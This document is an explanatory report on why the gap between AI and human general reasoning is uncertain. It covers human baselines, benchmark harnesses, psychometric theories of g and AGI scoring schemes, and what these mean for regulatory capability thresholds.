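# The Uncertain Gap Between AI and Human General Reasoning, and Why It Complicates Regulatory Thresholds

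## What general reasoning, human level and capability thresholds mean

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies use thresholds to decide which AI systems need extra safety measures. A threshold is a value set in advance, such as an amount of computation or a level of ability. Crossing it triggers a duty to run tests, notify a regulator, tighten security or pause. The thresholds discussed here apply to general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

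Many thresholds compare AI systems with people. That comparison is uncertain because psychologists only partly understand human reasoning and AI systems match it unevenly. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

### Reasoning, knowledge and skill

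General reasoning is the ability to draw sound conclusions and solve problems across many fields, including unfamiliar ones. Theories of how people do this differ, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, provides a working vocabulary. It divides mental ability into ten faculties and separates reasoning from memory and learning. Reasoning in this sense includes deduction, which draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, induction, which generalises from cases (the sun has risen every day so far, so it will rise tomorrow), and abduction, which looks for the best explanation of some observations, as well as analogy and mathematical reasoning. The everyday phrase "general reasoning" also covers problem solving, which the framework treats as a composite because a person has to represent the problem, recall relevant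 facts, split the problem into sub-goals, plan and then carry out the plan.

Knowledge can be mistaken for reasoning. A student can write out a remembered proof without working anything out, and a language model has read far more proofs than any student. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) therefore score general knowledge separately from what they call on-the-spot reasoning, which is solving new problems that nobody could solve using only learned habits and schemas.

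General reasoning also differs from skill at a practised task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is only the output of intelligence, which he defined as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. On this definition, two chess players of equal strength could differ greatly in intelligence if one needed ten thousand games to reach that strength and the other a hundred. Chollet offered the definition as useful for research, not as the only correct one. A regulator has some reason to resist it, because a system that learned to break into computer networks by brute repetition is no less dangerous than one that learned the same skill quickly. General reasoning still matters to a regulator because it affects how a system will perform at tasks that nobody has tested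 yet.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a broader and looser idea than general reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term for an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it means roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines it mainly by the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The same system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported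 the claim. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement more than it measures it. A system can also reason well in many fields and still fail most definitions of AGI, for example because it lacks a lasting memory.

### "Human level" on a single problem

"Human level" means performance equal to that of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Without the group and the conditions, the phrase has no fixed meaning.

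Problem A6 of the 2025 Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America, concerns a sequence that starts with 0 as term number 0. Each new term is 2*b*² + *b* + 1, where *b* is the previous term, so the sequence runs 0, 1, 4, 37, 2776 and so on. Contestants had to prove that for every whole number *k* from 1 upwards, term number 2^(*k*+1) minus twice term number 2^*k* is divisible by 2^(2*k*+2) but not by 2^(2*k*+3). Proving this for every *k* is difficult, but the case *k* = 1 is easy to check, because 2776 − 2 × 4 = 2768 = 16 × 173, which is a multiple of 16 but not of 32.

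Human level could mean the level of the median adult. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that 25% of people aged 16 to 65 in the participating OECD countries score at or below Level 1 in numeracy and another 31% at Level 2, which puts the median adult at Level 2. People at that level can read a doughnut chart and carry out a calculation with several steps, but almost none of them could begin on A6. The median score would be zero, so a system that left the page blank would count as human level.

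The students who enter the Putnam are a far stronger group, yet the median score among the 4,335 entrants was 2 points out of 120, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). The average was about 10 and the top score was 110, so "as good as a Putnam contestant" could mean scoring almost no points or almost all of them.

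Trained experts generally do better, but not always. Axiom, a company that builds an automatic theorem prover, had its staff try the same problems at a party on the day of the contest. *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (Axiom, 2026) reports that almost no one there solved A6. One mathematician recognised the branch of number theory and had the right idea, but still did not finish. The company's prover needed about five hours to solve it. The party was not a controlled test, but it suggests that "expert level" on A6 depends on which expert is tested and how long they have.

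No measurement exists for the best living person. The top Putnam score shows only how the best undergraduate did on one Saturday, under a six-hour limit. A whole research field, such as mathematics, has no single best person, because whoever leads in number theory will seldom lead in geometry.

Human level is different again for a team with tools. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI invited about forty strong undergraduates and specialists to try 23 questions from FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics. They worked in eight teams, with 4.5 hours and internet access. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports an average team score of 19%. If a question counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, the human score rises to 35%. An AI model of the time scored 22%, which was above human level by the first count and below it by the second. After adjusting for the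 difficulty of the full test, the post estimates that the most informative human figure is somewhere between 30% and 50%, and it calls the notion of a baseline "somewhat ambiguous".

Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, what access they had, or how much effort they made. Each of these details affected the answer here.

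### A profile of differences

Even with a fixed human comparison group, the human-AI gap varies by ability. For each ability, the gap is the system's score minus the group's score, so it can be positive for mathematics and negative for memory. The full set of scores is an ability profile, which researchers call jagged when the scores differ greatly.

Turning a profile into one number requires choosing weights. Suppose a system scores 30 points above the median adult in mathematics and 20 points below in memory. With equal weights, it is 5 points ahead on average. If memory counts three times as much as mathematics, the same system is 7.5 points behind. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten abilities equally and gave GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, a score of 57%. It received full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

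The jaggedness appears even between individual problems. Axiom's prover writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person can sketch a proof of problem A5 in a couple of paragraphs, but the prover's version ran to 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes, well over the time it needed for A6. Axiom concluded that nobody yet has a good theory of what makes a problem hard for a machine. Without one, regulators have little basis for assuming that a system able to do hard things can also do easier ones, or that a system which fails at something easy is harmless.

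As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems outscore the best undergraduates in formal mathematics contests and prove research-level results, and working mathematicians use them widely. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Even the strongest systems are still uneven. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first in Epoch's overall capabilities index in September, it led in mathematics but not in software engineering.

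### What a test score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The score depends on the model and also on its harness, the software that controls what the model can see, remember and use during the test.

Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *LEAP* how much a model's harness can matter. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, the twelve Putnam problems of 2025 and required proofs in Lean. The model solved none on its own, with 128 attempts at each problem, but solved all twelve inside their harness, LEAP.

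In LEAP, the model first drafts a proof in ordinary language and translates it into Lean. The harness returns the checker's error messages so that the model can revise. If that fails, the model splits the theorem into smaller lemmas. A language model acting as reviewer then rejects splits that do not make the problem easier, and the harness stores each proved lemma for reuse. Without the reviewer, LEAP failed on A5 in eight runs.

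Kung and colleagues conclude that the bare model's mathematics was good enough, but that it struggled to write valid code in Lean, a programming language. Their best evidence is that, on a separate set of olympiad problems, giving the model a correct proof in ordinary language barely improved its success at writing one in Lean. Anyone who saw only the zero would have judged the model's reasoning by its ability to write Lean.

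Burnell and colleagues admit that this is uncomfortable and compare it to concluding that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its components and people will use the whole system.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, including the attempts they allow, the instructions they try and the harness they build. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. This has happened with the Putnam problems, where LEAP, Axiom's prover and a third system all score twelve out of twelve, so Kung and colleagues can compare them only by running time. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate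 within two years of release.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk threshold states what likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) models such thresholds on those in older industries. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how much a system raises the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon, but nobody can yet estimate that chance reliably.

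A capability threshold is triggered when an AI system can do a specified thing, such as give working instructions for acquiring a weapon. Testers can examine that capability directly, but it is an imperfect proxy for risk because harm also depends on how many people would misuse the system, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may set their thresholds too strictly if they ask only whether a capability could cause disaster and not how likely that is.

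A compute threshold uses the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a proxy for its capability. The amount is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10^25 FLOP. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, optimisation and new designs can raise capability with no increase in computation. LEAP took a model from zero problems to twelve without any further training, so the computation that a threshold counts did not change.

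For this reason Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study, and would let capability thresholds trigger most safety measures. To set a capability threshold, a regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the paths by which a capability could lead to harm, and then find the level of capability at which the estimated risk passes the limit. Because risk estimates are so poor, they would inform the choice of threshold but not determine it.

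### From the study of the mind to a legal duty

When a threshold refers to human ability, a chain of seven links runs from psychology to the law.

| Link | What it supplies | How error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of human reasoning | A list of abilities to test | The list may be wrong for people, or may not fit machines |
| Test | Tasks for each ability | The tasks may measure something else, such as memory; they then lack construct validity |
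| Human baseline | The measured performance of a stated group on the same tasks | The group may be small, unusual or short of time |
| Score | The system's result | The harness or elicitation may be weak, or the benchmark saturated |
| Claim about ability | A statement about tasks outside the test | Success may not carry over |
| Forecast | An expected date for some level of ability | Forecasters may mean different things by the same term |
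| Legal trigger | The value at which a duty begins | The value may lose its connection with harm |

Some thresholds, such as those based on compute, need no human baseline. When a threshold does depend on one, an error in the baseline carries over into the threshold. Suppose a 2025 law had imposed duties on any model "above expert level in mathematics", as measured by Epoch AI's competition. Using the same answers to the same 23 questions, officials could have applied the duties to the model that scored 22% by taking the average team as the baseline, or exempted it by pooling the results of the eight teams. A forecaster who used the pooled baseline would have concluded that models had yet to cross the threshold.

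## What psychology knows and does not know about human reasoning

A threshold that compares AI with people depends on some account of what people can do. Psychologists have studied this in two largely separate ways. Some give sets of mental tests to many people and look at how the scores vary. Others run experiments on how people get from premises to a conclusion. Both approaches have produced findings that have been replicated many times, but psychologists still disagree about how to explain them.

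### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, including tests that look unrelated. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation across a wide range of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

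The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904, using measures of schoolchildren's performance. Every correlation he found was positive.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Loading on g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | | | | | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | – | | | | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | | | 0.80 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | | 0.75 |
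| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.67 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Spearman developed factor analysis to account for tables like this one using a small number of unobserved variables that could produce the correlations. In the simplest version there is only one, which Spearman called g, for general intelligence. Each measure has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and multiplying two measures' loadings gives the predicted correlation between them. For classics and French that is 0.96 × 0.88 = 0.84, and the children's actual figure was 0.83. The six loadings come close to reproducing all fifteen correlations in the table. The largest error is for French and pitch discrimination, where the predicted correlation is 0.59 and the actual one is 0.65.

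Squaring a measure's loading gives the share of the measure's variation that g accounts for. The six squares average 0.63, so g accounts for 63% of the variation in Spearman's data. In modern batteries, which contain more varied tests, g usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

Because g summarises differences between people, a g score only places someone relative to a population. It has no natural zero, and no particular amount of g counts as "human level".

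One factor was not enough, because some tests, such as two that both involve words, still correlate after allowing for g. Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, separated fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has accumulated. In 1993 John Carroll combined the results of a very large number of earlier studies into a three-level hierarchy of abilities. Other psychologists later merged it with the theory of Cattell and his student John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory.

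*General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes a common hierarchical model of cognitive abilities. The model has general ability, or g, at the top and about eight broad abilities below it, including fluid reasoning, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as deduction within fluid reasoning. Researchers have identified more than 80 narrow abilities.

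Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten-ability score for AI systems on this theory, but its list of abilities is not fully settled. Ilić and Gignac cite a version with about 16 broad abilities, and researchers recently split one broad ability, long-term retrieval, into two. Anyone who weights the abilities equally will get a different total from each version. The theory also merges models that disagree about the top of the hierarchy. *Giftedness* notes that Carroll accepted a general factor, while Horn and Cattell rejected one.

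### Four explanations for the same correlations

Psychologists agree that the correlations exist but not on what causes them. The oldest explanation is that g is a real capacity that people use in every mental task. Spearman compared it to energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought it might reflect the speed or efficiency of the brain. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares test scores under this view to the readings of mediocre thermometers, which agree because the same temperature causes them all. The alternative is that g resembles an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without causing any of them to do well. The main objection to the first view is that, after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what the capacity is.

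In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation, that the mind contains many small, independent processes and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 equally important processes and each test uses 50. Two tests will share about 25 by chance, so their scores will correlate at 25/50, or 0.5, even though there is no general ability. Critics point out that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas one might expect a general decline if abilities shared many processes. They also note that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the tasks look almost the same.

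Process overlap theory is a newer form of sampling that draws on research into working memory, the system that holds and manipulates information for short periods. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that each test item needs several processes, some specific to a field such as language and some general, such as controlling attention. No single process is necessary for every item. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a person can make up for a weak verbal process with another verbal process, but cannot make up for a weak general process with another general one. This creates a bottleneck, so weak control of attention would lower scores on many different tests.

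The fourth explanation, mutualism, is about development. Abilities start out unrelated and then help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations and so gets more practice at reasoning, which in turn helps the child to work out the meanings of new words. Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed an equation from ecology to describe this:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

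Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is its rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without the others, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it grow. When growth stops, the equation reduces to xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. Two abilities whose limits are uncorrelated and vary equally from person to person will still end up correlated if each helps the other. If the strength of that help is 0.27 in both directions, their final levels correlate at 2 × 0.27/(1 + 0.27²), or about 0.5.

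A single common factor with loadings of 0.71 also gives a correlation of 0.5, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A psychologist who sees only the test scores cannot tell which process produced them. The same is true for larger sets of tests. Van der Maas and colleagues report that a mutualism model in which all abilities strengthen each other equally implies exactly the same pattern of scores as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

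Telling these explanations apart requires other kinds of data, such as repeated tests of the same people. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning with visual patterns, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than the g-factor account did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. This is good evidence that abilities help each other develop, but both studies followed only two abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues themselves think a general capacity,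 sampling and mutualism could all play a part.

The dispute matters for AI because it affects how far a test score can be trusted to predict performance on other tasks. If a single capacity drove human performance, and AI systems had something like it, good results on a few tests would support predictions about many others. If the correlations come from overlap among human mental processes, or from how children develop, there is less reason to expect them in a machine that has a different design and does not develop as a child does.

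### How people reason in experiments

Even a complete theory of g would leave much of how people reason unexplained, just as we could know why some people multiply better than others without knowing how anyone multiplies. To learn how people reason, psychologists give them problems and study their mistakes.

The best-known problem is the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people see that they need the A, but many choose the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is on the back. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first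 128 students whom the psychologist Peter Wason tested got it right, while 46% chose A and 4.

Later success rates are a little higher. In *The Brain Structure and Intrinsic Characters of Falsification Thinking*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) cite a meta-analysis that found a 19% success rate on abstract versions, and report 16% and 12% in their own two groups of students. Mathematical training helps, though less than one might expect. In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, the two groups with the most training, one of them academics, had success rates of 39% and 37%.

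The content of a problem can help more than training. Suppose the cards represent people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Many more people now choose correctly (beer and 16), although the logic has not changed. But the benefit isn't reliable, since some studies found poor results even with plausible everyday rules.

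Belief also affects how people judge arguments. Consider the argument that all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, and therefore all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since the premises would allow roses to be some other thing with petals. Many people accept the argument anyway. In the 1980s the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues measured this by crossing valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the share of people in one of these experiments who called each kind of argument valid:

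| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Belief bias is well established, but the table also seems to show that people check the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable, and that pattern may not hold in general. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain it. One is that people accept believable conclusions and scrutinise the rest, and another is that an unbelievable conclusion prompts them to search for counterexamples. Trippas and colleagues combined 22 studies with 993 participants and separately measured how well people distinguish valid from invalid arguments and how readily they answer "valid", which the raw percentages mix together. Across the studies, believable conclusions made people readier to answer "valid" but did not generally make them worse at telling the difference.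 The effect varied with people's reasoning ability.

People do better at learning from very few examples. In 2015 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among twenty from that alphabet. People chose wrongly only 4.5% of the time. A standard neural network made about three times as many errors, but a program the researchers wrote to infer pen strokes did slightly better than people. That program could do little else, so learning from one example does not prove general reasoning. The people also had years of experience with other alphabets, the kind of prior knowledge Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

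These experiments make "human level" an awkward standard for reasoning. A system that matched typical students on the abstract card problem would fail it more than four times out of five. A law that treated "human-level deduction" as a sign of danger would apply to that system despite its poor logic.

### Whether language models reason in the same way

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human errors. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested both people and models on newly written versions of the card and syllogism problems. Like people, the models judged arguments partly by whether the conclusion was believable, and most of them did better with realistic card rules than with arbitrary ones. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are now several generations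 old.

People and models also differed on the card problem. Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. People overall did not do significantly better than that, but the larger models generally did. People tended to choose the two cards the rule mentioned. Models made that mistake less often and more often chose a card, such as the K, to which the rule didn't apply. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the models' exact errors depended somewhat on the scoring method. Still, two groups can get similar scores on a logic test while failing for different reasons, and those reasons may matter once the problems change.

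More recent work compares how much effort people and AI models spend on a problem. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before answering. The length of that working, counted in tokens (words or parts of words), is a rough measure of how much computation a problem took. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared this length with the time people needed on seven kinds of reasoning task and found correlations ranging from 0.34 to 0.89.

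*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) extended the comparison to finding the best explanation for an event. Each of 120 people read 40 very short stories from a set of 160. In one story, a man works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. Readers had to choose whether he jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance, which was the correct answer. After allowing for the length of each story, the correlation between human time and model tokens was between 0.23 and 0.55 for seven reasoning models. Squared, these correlations mean that the models' effort accounted for between 5% and 30% of the remaining variation in human time. People and models also tended to find the same items hard. People were right on 82.5% of the items that the model DeepSeek-R1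 answered correctly, but on only 47.8% of those it got wrong.

This is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than the word "effort" suggests. A hard problem may take longer for any system that has to search for an answer, however it works. DeepSeek-V3, a model without the special training, also tracked human time, at 0.20, and the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant. A model's written working is also an uncertain guide to what it computes. Arthur cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped models on some tasks as much as written reasoning did. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing how much a model was allowed to reason did not change how closely its effort matched people's, although the study covered only two models from one family.

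### When the same test measures something else

Comparing the reasoning ability of AI and humans by their test scores depends on what psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has this property across two groups if members with the same ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, members of different groups can get the same score but differ in ability.

A simple model of a test is score = *a* + *b* × ability + random error, where *a* is the expected score of someone with zero ability and *b* is the number of points each unit of ability adds. Invariance requires *a* and *b* to be the same in both groups. Suppose that for people *a* is 20 and *b* is 6, so a person who scores 80 has an ability of 10. Suppose a language model has seen many of the questions during training, which raises its *a* to 50 but leaves *b* at 6. If it scores 80, its ability is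 only 5.

The test may even measure a different ability in a model than in a person. In a digit-span test, a person hears a list of numbers and repeats it from memory. A language model that gets the list as text can still access the whole list when it answers, so a perfect score is little evidence of anything like human short-term memory. The format can also put the model at a disadvantage. A person can see at a glance how the shapes in a visual puzzle are arranged, while a model that receives the puzzle as rows of numbers must first reconstruct the picture, so a low score may reflect the format more than the model's reasoning.

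When researchers compare two groups of people, they can give both the same tests and check whether the same factors appear with the same loadings. Comparing people with AI systems is harder, partly because it is unclear what counts as the population of AI systems. Thousands of models may be slight variants of a few originals, and developers choose what to train them on.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and argues that tests based on CHC are incompatible with language models. Its evidence is weak. It emphasizes that eight models all got full marks on a 50-item knowledge test, and calculates that this would almost never happen by guessing. But the models could have known the answers, so the result shows only that the test was saturated.

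### A general factor in AI scores

Factor analysis of AI scores offers a partial check by treating each model as a test-taker. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, analysed the results of 29 models and found three correlated factors rather than one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these factors language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, and reports that comprehension, the largest, accounted for 33% of the variation the tests shared.

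Ilić and Gignac had far more data. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, leaving 591, and used scores from 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the human figure, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. The correlation was higher partly because some of the AI tests had thousands of questions, which reduces random error, and none tested spatial ability. Among tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

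The rest of the human hierarchy did not carry over as well. Ilić and Gignac had sorted the tests into four broad CHC abilities, but the statistical model based on them produced negative variances, which are impossible. They found only one narrower factor, a mixture of knowledge and reading. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, shows why the labels are doubtful. Ilić and Gignac had classed it as fluid reasoning, but in these models it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and only 0.45 with another fluid reasoning test.

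A strong general factor does not mean the models reason well in general. Three models that scored 10, 20 and 30 out of 100 on every test would produce perfect correlations between the tests, even though all three did poorly. Correlations can also arise because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, or because companies train on similar data and aim for the same benchmarks.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to separate general ability from general progress. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that an EU study has also applied to AI scores, to find the weighted total that captures the most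 variation between models.

| Data | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer, all models | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| Models from April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| Models from September 2024 onwards | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Removing the trend lowered the share from 90% to 77%, so general progress explains some of the pattern but not most of it. Krakauer attributes the later decline to specialisation. In 2023 companies mostly trained larger versions of similar models, but later began to use different designs, add tools and train models to reason at length.

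The decline is plausible but uncertain. Each of the two main periods contains only seven models, so one unusual model could change the result considerably. The 64% figure comes from only four models. Krakauer's statistical check did not confirm a second factor in any period where he could run it. Saturation could also have weakened the correlations, because the remaining differences between models on a saturated test are small and partly random. A larger study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, which suggests that the general factor is still strong.

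Krakauer also argues that, apart from the general factor, models trade off one ability against another. After subtracting the general component, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25 across five tests with similar amounts of leftover variation, even if there were no trade-offs. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive score on one test must be offset by negative scores on others.

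For a regulator who wants a single number, the variation that the general factor leaves unexplained matters as much as the factor itself, because a dangerous skill could lie in that variation. By Krakauer's figures, a general score would have left 8% of the variation between models unexplained in the year to March 2024 and 23% in the following six months.

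## How AI systems are scored against human mental abilities

To compare an AI system with people across many abilities, researchers have to choose which abilities to test, how to test them and how to combine the results. Four recent schemes make these choices differently, so the same system can meet a cut-off under one scheme and miss it under another.

### The AGI score

The best-known scheme is the AGI score, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. A system that matched the scheme's benchmark, a well-educated adult, would score 100%. The score covers ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth 10 points divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe) 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1.

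The tasks are based on tests that psychologists give to people. In a theory-of-mind question, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. A planning question asks for a 14-day trip to three cities, with direct flights between only some of them and a friend to meet on certain dates. For adaptation, the scheme uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to infer the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong" after each card. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored zero on all five.

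| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
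| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but only 7 came from reasoning. Another 12 came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment. Vision added 4 points, hearing added 6, and working-memory tasks that involve pictures or a mix of senses added 2. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the 57% score does not show how well the systems of late 2026 would perform.

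The scheme describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this approach because a system can do well on a particular dataset without being able to do the task in general, and because companies sometimes train on material very close to the test. They advise graders to rephrase questions or write similar new ones. However, two careful graders can give the same system different totals. That is tolerable in a public debate, where readers can judge whose grading is more reasonable, but it would be a problem in a law, because a developer whose system scored one point over the legal threshold could look for a more generous grader.

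The human standard is also less definite than it looks. A score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not the average of some group of graduates, so a well-educated adult who had forgotten calculus would score below 100%. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when somebody prompts it. But Aguilera Briones credits the scheme with taking its list of abilities from existing theory, which prevents anyone from quietly dropping an ability after seeing that a favoured system is bad at it.

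Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. The number of abilities is also a choice. If psychologists had not split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and GPT-5 had received the average of its two scores for a single memory ability, its total would be 61% instead of 57%.

A more serious complaint is that an average can hide a severe weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing new memories. Its speed earns 9 points towards AGI, yet it cannot retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about their own score, saying that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

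### Averages that penalise weak spots

An arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses at a fixed rate, so ten more points in mathematics cancel out ten fewer in memory, however bad the memory already is. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs a way to store what is learned. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree in principle, since they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but their formula still lets strong abilities make up for weak ones.

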